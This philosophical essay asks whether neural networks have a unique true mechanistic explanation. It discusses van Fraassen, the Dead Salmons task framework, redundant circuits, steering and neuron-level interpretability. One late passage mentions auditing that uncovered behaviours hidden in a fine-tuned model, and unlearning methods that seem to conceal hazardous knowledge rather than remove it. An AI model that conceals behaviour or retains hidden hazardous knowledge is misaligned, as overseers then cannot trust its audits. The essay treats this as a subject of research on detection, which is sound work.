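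In networks that do modular addition, two explanations really do compete. Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm above the Clock and described an alternative, the Pizza. As *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains, a Clock circuit computes the sum of the angles, while a Pizza circuit adds the two points on the circle, cosine to cosine and sine to sine. With p = 7, both 5 + 4 and 1 + 1 give 2. The Clock puts both sums at the same point, (−0.22, 0.97). The Pizza puts 5 + 4 at (−1.12, −1.41) and 1 + 1 at (1.25, 1.56), in opposite directions, so a later part of the network has to treat opposite directions alike.

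The Clock and Pizza accounts describe the same step in the same terms, and they can't both be true of one circuit. A more abstract account may cover both, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* credits recent work with bringing all the known addition algorithms under one framework. Someone who wants to know what networks that add have in common should prefer that account. It can be true alongside the more specific account of a network, but it doesn't make the Clock account true of a network that runs the Pizza algorithm.

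The same holds for many of the XOR circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted. In the three-unit network, the circuit with h1 and the circuit with h3 are answers to the same question at the same level. We would need some other reason to accept both as they stand, for instance that the choice between them doesn't affect anything we want to do with the explanation.

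## How the purpose of an explanation decides what counts as a good one

Whether it matters which of two circuits we accept depends on what we want to know. On the interest-relative view, what counts as a good explanation depends partly on the question and the purpose of asking it. The best-known version of this view is in van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980), which treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argues that neither our scientific theories nor the event itself determines which answer we are looking for.

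### Why this rather than that

One event can have several true explanations. Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson of a death in a road accident. A doctor might name multiple haemorrhage as the cause, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake, and a town planner the tall shrubs at the corner. Their answers differ in what they hold fixed as well as in the cause they name. The planner holds the brakes fixed and imagines lower shrubs, while the carriage-builder holds the shrubs fixed and imagines better brakes.

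Van Fraassen describes a why-question by its topic, its contrast class and its relevance relation. The topic is the fact that needs explaining. The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic, and someone asking the question assumes that only the topic is true. The relevance relation determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. For example, "because he was hungry" may explain why Adam ate the apple rather than giving it back to Eve, but not why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, even though the topic is the same in both cases.

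We can ask two such questions about a single output of the h1/h2 network, its answer of "true" on (1, 0).

| Input | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 (false) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 (true) |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 (false) |

Suppose we ask why the network answers "true" on (1, 0) rather than on (0, 0). The reason is that h1 is 1 on (1, 0) and 0 on (0, 0). h2 is 0 on both, so it doesn't explain the difference. If we ask instead why the network answers "true" on (1, 0) rather than on (1, 1), the reason is that h2 is 0 on (1, 0) but not on (1, 1). h1 doesn't explain this difference, because it is higher on (1, 1), which by itself would push the output further towards "true". One person can therefore explain the output by h1 and another by h2 without disagreeing.

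The relevance relation adds a further choice. Van Fraassen points out that "because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" can both answer why blood circulates, since one gives a cause and the other a function. Someone who asks about the XOR network's output could likewise want to know which activations led to it, or why anyone gave the network weights with this effect. In a trained network, the training process and its examples would explain the weights.

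Van Fraassen is less confident about how to judge answers. He suggests asking how likely the stated reason is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer does better or makes it irrelevant. But he insists that more information would not remove the dependence on context. An omniscient being could answer any why-question, but its knowledge would not be an explanation until it took an interest in something in particular. A researcher with all the weights of a small network is in nearly the same position, because the weights don't explain anything until the researcher has a particular question about the network.

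Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, applies these ideas to machine learning, where the person asking is often affected by a decision. An applicant rejected by a classifier might ask which small change to the application would have led to acceptance, or why the organisation used this classifier rather than another. Räz warns that a contrast can exclude what needs explaining, since someone who asks only how to change the application takes the classifier for granted.

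Räz also denies that every explanation needs a contrast. If a classifier is simple enough, a complete description of it answers every contrastive question. The XOR network is simple enough because it outputs "true" exactly when its inputs add up to more than 0.5 and less than 1.5. It therefore outputs "false" for (0, 0), where the total is 0, and for (1, 1), where the total is 2. Few interesting networks have such a short description, so people who want to understand them have to choose which questions to ask.

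### Can anything explain anything?

Audiences differ in what they want explained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, one may want an explanation of the photoelectric effect and another of why the sun bends starlight. People who think explanation is objective can accept this. They can't accept the stronger claim that, even after we specify exactly which fact we want to explain, whether something explains it still depends on our interests. The entry describes it as natural to interpret van Fraassen as making this stronger claim.

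Kitcher and Salmon (1987) argue in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* that the stronger claim makes explanation trivial. In van Fraassen's formal theory, a statement is relevant if it bears the relevance relation to the topic and contrast class, and the theory puts no limit on what this relation can be. For any two true statements, we can choose a relation that connects the first, and nothing else, to the second, so that the first is the only explanation of the second.

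Kitcher and Salmon's example is the question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on some other day that year, with "astral influence" as the relevance relation. An accurate account of the positions of the stars and planets would then count as an answer, and astrological theory might even predict the death from it. They think we should reject the question, because according to modern science there is no astral influence.

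A similar trick works on networks. Suppose we add a third hidden unit that copies input a but has zero weight to the output. If every unit whose activation differs between two inputs counts as relevant, this idle unit explains why the network answers "true" on (1, 0) rather than on (0, 0). Researchers make a similar mistake when they conclude from a successful probe that the network uses the property the probe predicts. An unrestricted relevance relation, like an unrestricted alignment map, lets people build the answer they want into the method.

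Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, defend van Fraassen, drawing on a reply by Alan Richardson. They quote van Fraassen's statement that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors could be relevant, and the context only selects among them, so van Fraassen would also reject the question about Kennedy and the stars. Kitcher and Salmon knew the passage but applied it only to judging answers. Lloyd and Anderson argue that it applies earlier, when we decide whether a question deserves an answer. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, likewise holds that the objection misunderstands the role of context.

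Kitcher and Salmon also argue that if van Fraassen does limit the relevance relation, he must accept that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting what we observe, which he denies. Lloyd and Anderson think he can avoid this, because the limit only has to come from the theories that scientists accept. In their example, someone asks why one member of a group developed lung cancer, and wants an answer in terms of smoking history. Someone else could dismiss the question on the basis of a rival scientific theory, but not on a tarot reader's word that smoking is irrelevant.

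Realists also have to consult current science to find out what is relevant, so Lloyd and Anderson expect both sides to accept, give and judge the same explanations in practice. They conclude that the study of explanation can't settle the dispute about realism. Their argument seems right about practice, but it gives realists no reason to give up their view. Van Fraassen's positive claims can also still be challenged, and *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) criticises the ideas that context selects a relevance relation and that it selects a contrast.

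In a network, we can directly test whether a unit is relevant instead of relying on accepted theory. We can set the idle unit to any value and the output will not change, so the unit is irrelevant in every context. Researchers therefore can't say whatever they like about a network, even if explanations depend on interests. But this test doesn't settle which explanation to prefer among those that refer only to units the output depends on.

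### Simplifying for a purpose

An explanation also has an audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) with van Fraassen's book as a classic statement of the pragmatic approach. Achinstein starts from the act of explaining, in which people say something with the intention of making a subject understandable to others. We therefore judge explanations partly by whether they suit the audience and the kind of answer it wants. A true account of a network in terms of cosines may be ideal for a mathematician and useless to a rejected applicant.

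Scientists' explanations constantly use idealisations, which are assumptions they know to be false and often have no plans to remove. In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Angela Potochnik argues that this is reasonable because the aim is understanding. Most phenomena involve many causal patterns, and an idealised model makes one of them visible by misdescribing or ignoring the rest. Which pattern is worth showing depends on the researchers' interests.

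The OR/AND explanation of the XOR network is an idealisation in this sense. It treats h1 as true or false, although h1 is the sum of the inputs. This does no harm if the inputs are always 0 or 1, and it makes the logic easier to see. But it can give wrong predictions when an input meant to be 1 is 0.8, so someone who expects imprecise inputs needs a different explanation.

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Andrés Páez draws a similar conclusion about explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect. He argues that researchers should aim for understanding and first say what it would mean for a particular group of people to understand a model. Philosophers usually require explanations to be true, but a true and complete explanation of many machine-learning models would be too complex to follow. Páez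 therefore recommends simpler models that approximate the original, such as a short decision tree that mimics a large network.

Critics think this gives up too much. Räz discusses the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who rejects such approximations because they are bound to be wrong somewhere and would rather build models that people can understand directly. Räz thinks a good explanation must be both understandable and grounded in facts, but these requirements conflict. A complete history of how a network came to produce an output would be factual but would overwhelm any reader. Räz accepts idealisations as long as people label them, but worries that the labels tend to disappear when others repeat the explanation.

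We can't judge from a label alone how wrong an idealised explanation is, or what it gets wrong. To judge that, we have to say which questions we want the explanation to answer and how we will count its mistakes.

### Writing a purpose down as a task

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a way to do this. Its title refers to a 2009 study that showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions, because the researchers had run very many comparisons without correcting for it. The paper treats an explanation of a network as a simpler model that stands in for the network and answers questions about it. An interpretability task has three ingredients:

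- μ, a distribution over queries, which says which questions we will ask about the network and how often. A query might be "what is the output on this input?" or "what would it be if this unit were set to 0?"
- E, the class of admissible explanations, such as circuits, linear probes or alignments with an algorithm.
- D, an error measure, which says how far an explanation's answer to a query is from the network's own answer.

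The expected error of an explanation e is the average of D over queries drawn from μ:

L(e) = average over q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The best explanation in E is the one with the lowest expected error. The task is identifiable if only one explanation in E has this error, ignoring harmless differences.

Familiar tests such as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) are special cases. For IIA, we make every swap equally likely, let E contain the possible alignments between the algorithm and the network, and let D be 0 when the predicted output matches the network's and 1 when it does not. IIA is then 1 − L. *The Dead Salmons* makes the choice of queries explicit, whereas other researchers often follow convention.

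According to the paper, no single explanation of a network is the correct one, because the appropriate description depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to describe the network will ask about its ordinary behaviour, someone who wants to predict it will ask about new kinds of input, and someone who wants to control it will ask about interventions. But once we have chosen μ, E and D, finding the best explanation is an objective problem whose solution depends only on the network and the task.

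This is a milder position than the one many people attribute to van Fraassen. Woodward and Ross (2025), in *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, suggest that in a thoroughly pragmatic theory, we can't remove the contextual element by making the context explicit. On the *Dead Salmons* account, we can remove it by writing down the task. A realist could accept that much, although disputes about explanations may reappear as disputes about tasks.

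### A network with a spare path

The paper's main illustration is a network with two paths that each do the whole job. Let the input x be 0 or 1. Two hidden units, c1 and c2, both copy x, and the output is c1 OR c2. The network therefore always outputs x. Consider three explanations of how it does so:

- "reads c1": the output is whatever c1 is.
- "reads c2": the output is whatever c2 is.
- "reads either": the output is 1 if c1 or c2 is 1.

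If we only ask what the network outputs when nobody interferes with it, all three explanations are always right, so each has an expected error of zero and the task is not identifiable. A preference for simplicity can't choose between "reads c1" and "reads c2", because they are equally simple, and the paper proves that no preference that treats the two units alike could choose between them. Preferring simplicity would make things worse by ruling out "reads either".

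Now suppose we also ask what happens when we ablate one unit, which here means setting it to 0. With two inputs and three conditions (no change, c1 ablated, c2 ablated), there are six queries, which we weight equally. When x is 0, the network and all three explanations give 0 in every condition. When x is 1, they differ:

| | No change | c1 set to 0 | c2 set to 0 | Errors in six queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
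| Network | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| "Reads c1" | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| "Reads c2" | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| "Reads either" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Reads either" is now the only explanation with no errors, and the task is identifiable. The paper's version also lets us set a unit to 1, which gives ten queries. "Reads c1" then gets two wrong, because the network outputs 1 both when x is 1 and we set c1 to 0, and when x is 0 and we set c2 to 1. "Reads c2" makes the same two mistakes with c1 and c2 swapped, and "reads either" still makes none. Setting c2 to 1 when x is 0 is the same as swapping in its value from the other input, so IIA would also have exposed the mistake.

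If E contains only single-path explanations, however, the richer queries don't help us choose between them, because "reads c1" and "reads c2" each have an expected error of one sixth. Since the lowest error is above zero, no admissible explanation fits the network completely.

### How much a fixed task settles

The example shows that fixing a purpose need not produce a unique answer. There is a fact about which single-path explanations are best, but two of them tie. These two are incompatible because they locate the same behaviour in different places. "Objective" therefore means that everyone who accepts the task should agree on which explanations are best, even if there is more than one.

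The paper proves that dropping queries can't shrink the set if some admissible explanation answers every query correctly. Any such explanation stays perfect when we drop queries, and others may become perfect too. If we stop ablating c2, for instance, "reads c2" becomes a perfect explanation alongside "reads either".

The best explanation still depends on the task the researcher sets. Suppose a researcher allows only single-path explanations and ablates only c1. "Reads c2" gets all four remaining queries right and "reads c1" gets one wrong, so "reads c2" is the unique best explanation. For a colleague who ablates only c2, "reads c1" is the unique best explanation. Each result is objective once the researcher has fixed the task, and each researcher could have predicted it before running the test.

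The one-sided task would be reasonable in some circumstances. An engineer who plans to delete c1 to save memory should rely on "reads c2", and one who plans to delete c2 should rely on "reads c1". Here two incompatible explanations are each the best available for someone's purpose, as a pluralist would like to show, but only because we have left out "reads either", which answers every query correctly and would serve both engineers equally well. In general, an explanation that is right about everything has zero expected error however we weight the queries. Two purposes can therefore call for different explanations, with none that is best for both, only when every admissible explanation is wrong about something. This is usually true of large networks, because their exact descriptions are too long for anyone to use, so Potochnik's point about idealisation applies fully to them.

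A purpose also leaves much of the task open. The goal of switching off a behaviour, for example, doesn't determine how often to ablate each unit, whether to count near misses, or how long an explanation may be. Such details can greatly affect the result. In the h1/h2 network, changing only the rule for when an output counts as correct reduced the IIA from 1 to 0.625. Two people with the same goal could therefore, in good faith, define different tasks and reach different conclusions.

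*The Dead Salmons* admits that nothing in its framework stops researchers from choosing a task that makes their favourite explanation win, but it requires them to report the choice. If they considered only two candidate explanations, readers can then see that this restriction was an assumption and not a finding. It adds that researchers already make such restrictions whenever they choose a method, usually without saying so. Reporting is a good answer to the worry about hidden choices, but it helps less when people openly disagree about which task to use. They would then need some outside reason to prefer one, such as success on practical problems, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team now uses as a guide.

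The paper excludes studies of whether explanations serve the purpose of helping people understand, because the framework measures how well an explanation matches the system. It does suggest limiting E to explanations that people can simulate in their heads, which would have only a handful of interacting components. But the understanding that Páez and Achinstein care about also depends on what a particular audience already knows, which D doesn't measure.

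One of the paper's practical recommendations is to test explanations against null models. This means applying the same method to networks that lack the mechanism researchers are looking for, such as copies with random weights, and checking whether the real network does better. A result that beats all 20 of 20 random copies has a p-value of 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. One experiment used linear probes on the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomised copies at any layer. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

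A null model would not help choose between "reads c1" and "reads c2", since each describes a path that works and both would easily beat a random network. For ties like this, the paper advises reporting the whole set of best explanations. After the ordinary queries on the network with the spare path, the right report is that either path is enough and that the evidence fits both explanations.

This is easy with three candidates but much harder with the 910,000 perfect circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in a typical wider network, where a useful report would have to describe what the circuits share. The set of candidates can also change with further testing. We knew which interventions would separate the paths in the small example, but in a large network a spare path may work only on some inputs. The paper acknowledges that finding the right interventions in advance is an open problem.

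## The case for one true explanation

Realists can agree that a researcher's purpose determines which questions to ask about a network and how precise the answers must be. But they hold that the network runs a particular algorithm whichever questions we ask, and that a true explanation describes that algorithm. In support, they point to the way networks generalise, successful interventions on parts of networks, agreement between independent investigations, and the simplicity and unity of good explanations.

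### Structure that generalising networks must contain

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the most explicit version of the argument from generalisation. Their Explanatory View Hypothesis holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. The world, they argue, has regularities. A complete record of a pendulum's positions over an hour would be very long, for example, but an equation and the starting conditions reproduce all of it. Training data come from the world, so they contain such regularities too. A network that gives right answers on new inputs must have learned some of them, whereas a network trained on randomised data may memorise its examples but does not generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of a network's behaviour, in terms of the structure it has learned, its "ur-explanation", after the German prefix for "original".

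A researcher's explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. To measure this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the intermediate values in the explanation with the network's activations at each layer. Getting the outputs right is not enough. We can try this on the h1/h2 network with three explanations that all give the right answers:

| Input | h1, h2 | Total, excess over 1 | OR, AND | Only a, only b |
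|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The arithmetic explanation matches all eight activations, the OR/AND explanation seven, and the only-a/only-b explanation four. But OR and AND perfectly match h1 − h2 and h2, and the definition doesn't say which translations to allow. A full trace of the network's arithmetic also matches perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and consider it a poor one because it is neither concise nor illuminating, so they need some standard besides faithfulness.

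In the case for one true explanation, the claim that generalising networks have learned some structure is well supported and hard to deny. The claim that there is only one ur-explanation is much less secure. It appears among the conclusions, but the reasoning that leads up to it supports only the claim that there is at least one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a third claim as a conjecture, without arguments. The strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system within some class of complexity, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no explanation could convey to a human. They think interpretability research can't succeed unless some version is true. If the principle is false, there could still be one true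 explanation, but nobody could state it, and researchers could only compare approximations of an explanation they don't understand.

The main objection to the argument is that a network can have structure and still be correctly divided into variables and steps in more than one way. Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of explanations for one XOR network. A realist can reply that XOR on 0s and 1s has only four inputs, so the network has no new cases to generalise to and the argument doesn't apply. This is a fair reply for XOR, but GPT-2 does generalise, and Chen and colleagues found two working circuits in it that barely overlap.

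Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede a good deal to the view that explanation depends on interests. They say the ideal explanation depends on the concepts its audience already has and on what the audience wants to do. Someone who must guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to make a crude change to its behaviour. Their realism therefore allows many summaries of one target, but two equally precise summaries can't both be faithful if they give conflicting accounts of the same step.

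### Parts that we can manipulate

The claim of uniqueness is based on the no-miracles argument, which Hilary Putnam made about science in general. Scientific theories have accurately predicted things that nobody had yet observed, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. So our best theories are probably close to true, and the things they refer to, such as electrons, probably exist.

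Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this argument twice. They first apply it to the network itself, which they treat as a kind of theory because it condenses data and predicts new cases. Its success would be miraculous if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They then apply the argument to a researcher's explanation of the network, which they also treat as a theory. If the explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations work as representations, then the explanation probably approximates the ur-explanation.

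Critics of the no-miracles argument object that it ignores base rates. Suppose a network has 1,000 candidate explanations, only one of them true, and each false one has a 1% chance of passing the tests. About ten false ones will pass along with the true one, so an explanation that passes has only about a 1 in 11 chance of being true. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann (2016) reply that we can estimate the base rate from a field's record. If most of its theories pass demanding tests that false theories usually fail, most of them must be true.

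Interpretability can't yet rely on this reply, because false explanations can pass its tests. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The reply is more convincing for explanations that predict something new. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names they hadn't used in training, the maps for random models failed.

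The philosopher Ian Hacking relied less on prediction. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he described an experiment in which physicists looking for quarks changed the charge on a tiny niobium ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. "If you can spray them", he wrote, "then they are real." He thought we should believe in electrons because physicists use them as tools to investigate other things. He didn't have the same confidence in theories about electrons, since physicists who disagree about those theories can use the same equipment.

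The nearest equivalent in interpretability is steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. If turning up a feature for some topic makes the model write about that topic, one might conclude that the feature is real. Each neuron in a transformer's MLP blocks, which resemble the hidden layer of the XOR network, adds a fixed vector to a running total that passes from layer to layer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap (2026) found that these vectors steer open models about as well as vectors that researchers obtain by training. Sparse autoencoders have done worse, and Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that even simple baselines beat them on the steering benchmark AxBench.

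So quite different sets of vectors can steer a model, and successful steering does not show that any one set is the real features. Even an arbitrary vector may work. In the XOR network on the input (0, 0), adding 3 to h1 and 1 to h2 raises the output from 0 to 3 − 2 = 1 and changes the answer to "true", though we would not call (3, 1) a feature of the network.

Hacking could reply that we must understand something's causal powers well enough to use it to study something else, and not just to produce an effect. Shone and Dunlap come close to this by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden in the model. They also tested "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most appear to hide the knowledge without removing it.

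This is good evidence that Shone and Dunlap understand what many of the neurons do. But the dispute is about which algorithm the neurons carry out, not whether they exist, and Hacking's argument was never meant to choose between theories. In a network with two redundant paths, for example, both paths are real and we can manipulate either, so manipulation doesn't show which explanation of the network is right.

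### Independent investigations that agree

When people using different methods arrive at the same answer, the simplest explanation is usually that they have found something real. When their answers differ, that is a warning sign. *The Dead Salmons* notes that groups of neuroscientists got different results when they analysed the same brain data to answer the same question. Interpretability has a similar problem, since two sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds shared just 30% of their features.

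In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire proposed going back to neurons. Researchers had mostly stopped studying them because many seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. The best-known example in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons makes unrelated things share a neuron as long as they don't interfere. Many such arrangements would work almost equally well, so which things share a neuron would be arbitrary. Researchers would have to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate them before studying them.

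Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. Smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for cars where a larger network had several for specific kinds of car. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape found in both.

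Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he roughly estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron adds related meanings as it develops. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

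*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tested such descriptions on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that routes each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. Using a description, a judge model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The judge also predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token, and these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

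Shone and Dunlap came to similar conclusions by studying what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". Shone and Dunlap measured these contributions with the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Elie's *J-space, open models* explains that a researcher slightly changes the activations at one layer, records how the last layer changes, and averages the result over many prompts. This average shows which tokens a change at that layer makes more or less likely.

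Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

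Two teams using different models and measures have found that most neurons have one main role. This helps realists in two ways. Neurons are part of the network, so they don't depend on the random seed of a second network. They also make feature splitting less arbitrary, because the network, not the researcher, determines whether there is one neuron for cars or several.

One objection is that "one job" can be defined loosely. Cammarata says that his percentages depend on how far a researcher looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. If any associated idea counts as an offshoot of the main job, hardly any neuron could have two jobs. He replies that a single score matters less than why several things share a neuron, and that researchers can watch the offshoots grow during training. The tests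 by Tigges and colleagues are a better reply, because nobody could use a vague description to predict a neuron's activations token by token. The comparison with random text is less demanding, since even a broad description could pass it.

Lewis Smith had raised a similar worry about features in general in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He distinguished the weak claim that networks represent many features as directions in activation space from the strong claim that they represent essentially all features this way. He considered the weak claim well supported and the strong claim much more speculative. In the comments, he explained that a mechanism that is hard to describe in terms of directions with specific functions would be evidence against the strong claim. He warned that its defenders could avoid such evidence by making the word "feature" vaguer.

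Events since then have partly supported him. If Cammarata is right, polysemantic neurons are no longer strong evidence that many hidden directions are packed into the same neurons. Other features seem to occupy several dimensions. *Thinking in Silico*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes a vision model's representation of a rabbit as a small space with the ears in one place and the face in another. Balsam expects researchers to need a separate tool for each part of a transformer, and thinks the MLP blocks are already fairly tractable. But each neuron adds a single fixed direction, so the neuron results also show that describing MLP blocks as directions with specific functions works better than sceptics expected. Realists disagree here, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that features are generally not neurons and compare them to subatomic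 particles that we have to discover.

Simple parts can still add up to a complicated explanation. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needs 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000, while the largest needs 21.5%, or about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues' result is also less impressive than it first appeared, because they left a group of always-active neurons untouched. When inneratom-ai includes that group, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. A description of 286,000 neurons at work on one token might be accurate, but nobody could follow it as an algorithm.

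Other critics doubt that the results show as much as people hope. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that the choice of test prompts matters because one aim of the field is to predict harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

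The bigger limitation for uniqueness is that researchers can agree about units and still disagree about algorithms. The rival XOR circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted were all made of the same neurons. Networks also don't always converge on one way of doing a task. Earlier studies described in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit for indirect object identification, while Pythia models of all sizes use a different one. A realist can still hold that each network has its own true explanation, but can't argue that an explanation must be true of one network because researchers found it in others.

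### Simplicity, unification and truth

When two explanations pass the same tests, scientists often prefer the simpler one or the one that connects more facts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from the dispute between Chughtai's and Stander's groups about networks that combine shuffles, and ask which of two competing explanations to prefer. They call a property an explanatory virtue if it reliably indicates truth, and distinguish virtues from the properties that researchers merely happen to value. They collect them from four traditions in the philosophy of science:

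- From Bayesian accounts, they take accuracy, precision (how much an explanation rules out), prior plausibility, and the ability to account for several observations together.
- From Thomas Kuhn, they add consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is success on data that nobody had when they made the explanation.
- From Karl Popper and David Deutsch, they take falsifiability and being hard to vary.
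- From Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's account of explanation, they take the use of general laws.

They define most of these mathematically. Suppose an explanation implies that two lamps are always both on or both off, with equal probability, and we then see both on. The explanation gives this a probability of 1/2. It also gives each lamp a probability of 1/2 of being on, so the probability of seeing both on would be 1/4 if the lamps were unrelated. The explanation's "co-explanation" is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities, which here is 1 bit. It measures how much the explanation gains by treating the observations together. Unification is the average co-explanation over the observations that might occur.

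An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log(accuracy) − complexity, so that any small change either fits the data less well or adds more complexity than the gain in accuracy justifies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations.

They then rate how well four methods take account of the virtues. Clustering groups similar inputs or activations and represents each group by a typical member. It yields testable predictions but no causal explanation. Sparse autoencoders give a partial causal explanation, but some latents have little effect on the model's output, so researchers could change them freely and the explanation is only moderately hard to vary. Circuits give a full causal explanation but do poorly on fruitfulness and unification, because researchers usually study each circuit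 separately. Compact proofs, the method that Wu and colleagues used for the networks that combine shuffles, do best overall because the method favors accurate, simple explanations. None of the methods does well on general laws.

These ratings help people choose a method, but they don't help them choose between two circuits that the same method produced. The individual virtues don't guarantee a unique choice either. Many explanations can be hard to vary at once, just as a function can have many local maxima. And none of the virtues gives a reason to choose between redundant parts, such as h1 and h3 in the three-unit XOR network.

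Simplicity can also be measured in several ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it, and these measures can rank explanations differently. Researchers usually judge the simplicity of a sparse autoencoder's explanations by the number of active latents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length instead avoided unwanted feature splitting, gave a principled way to choose the autoencoder's size, and ensured a unique explanation. That uniqueness depends on adopting their measure, so a realist has to show that the shortest description is also the true one.

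Choosing the simplest explanation can lead us to the wrong one. The formula (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) uses four logical operations, and (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a) uses five. If we preferred the shorter formula, we would choose the OR/AND algorithm for every XOR network, including the g1/g2 network, which runs the other one. We can correct this mistake by swapping activations, but when no test separates two explanations, we can't tell whether simplicity has led us to the right one. Making the network itself simpler doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The follow-up study on small networks described earlier found that training networks towards sparse connections was only weakly associated with unique circuits.

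Van Fraassen holds that virtues like simplicity are reasons to use a theory, not reasons to believe it. The full trace of a network's arithmetic supports this view. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate the trace high on accuracy, precision, consistency and falsifiability, and low on simplicity, unification, fruitfulness and general laws. Every statement in the trace is true. If it is still a bad explanation, the virtues it lacks must depend on something besides truth, such as how much it helps a person understand.

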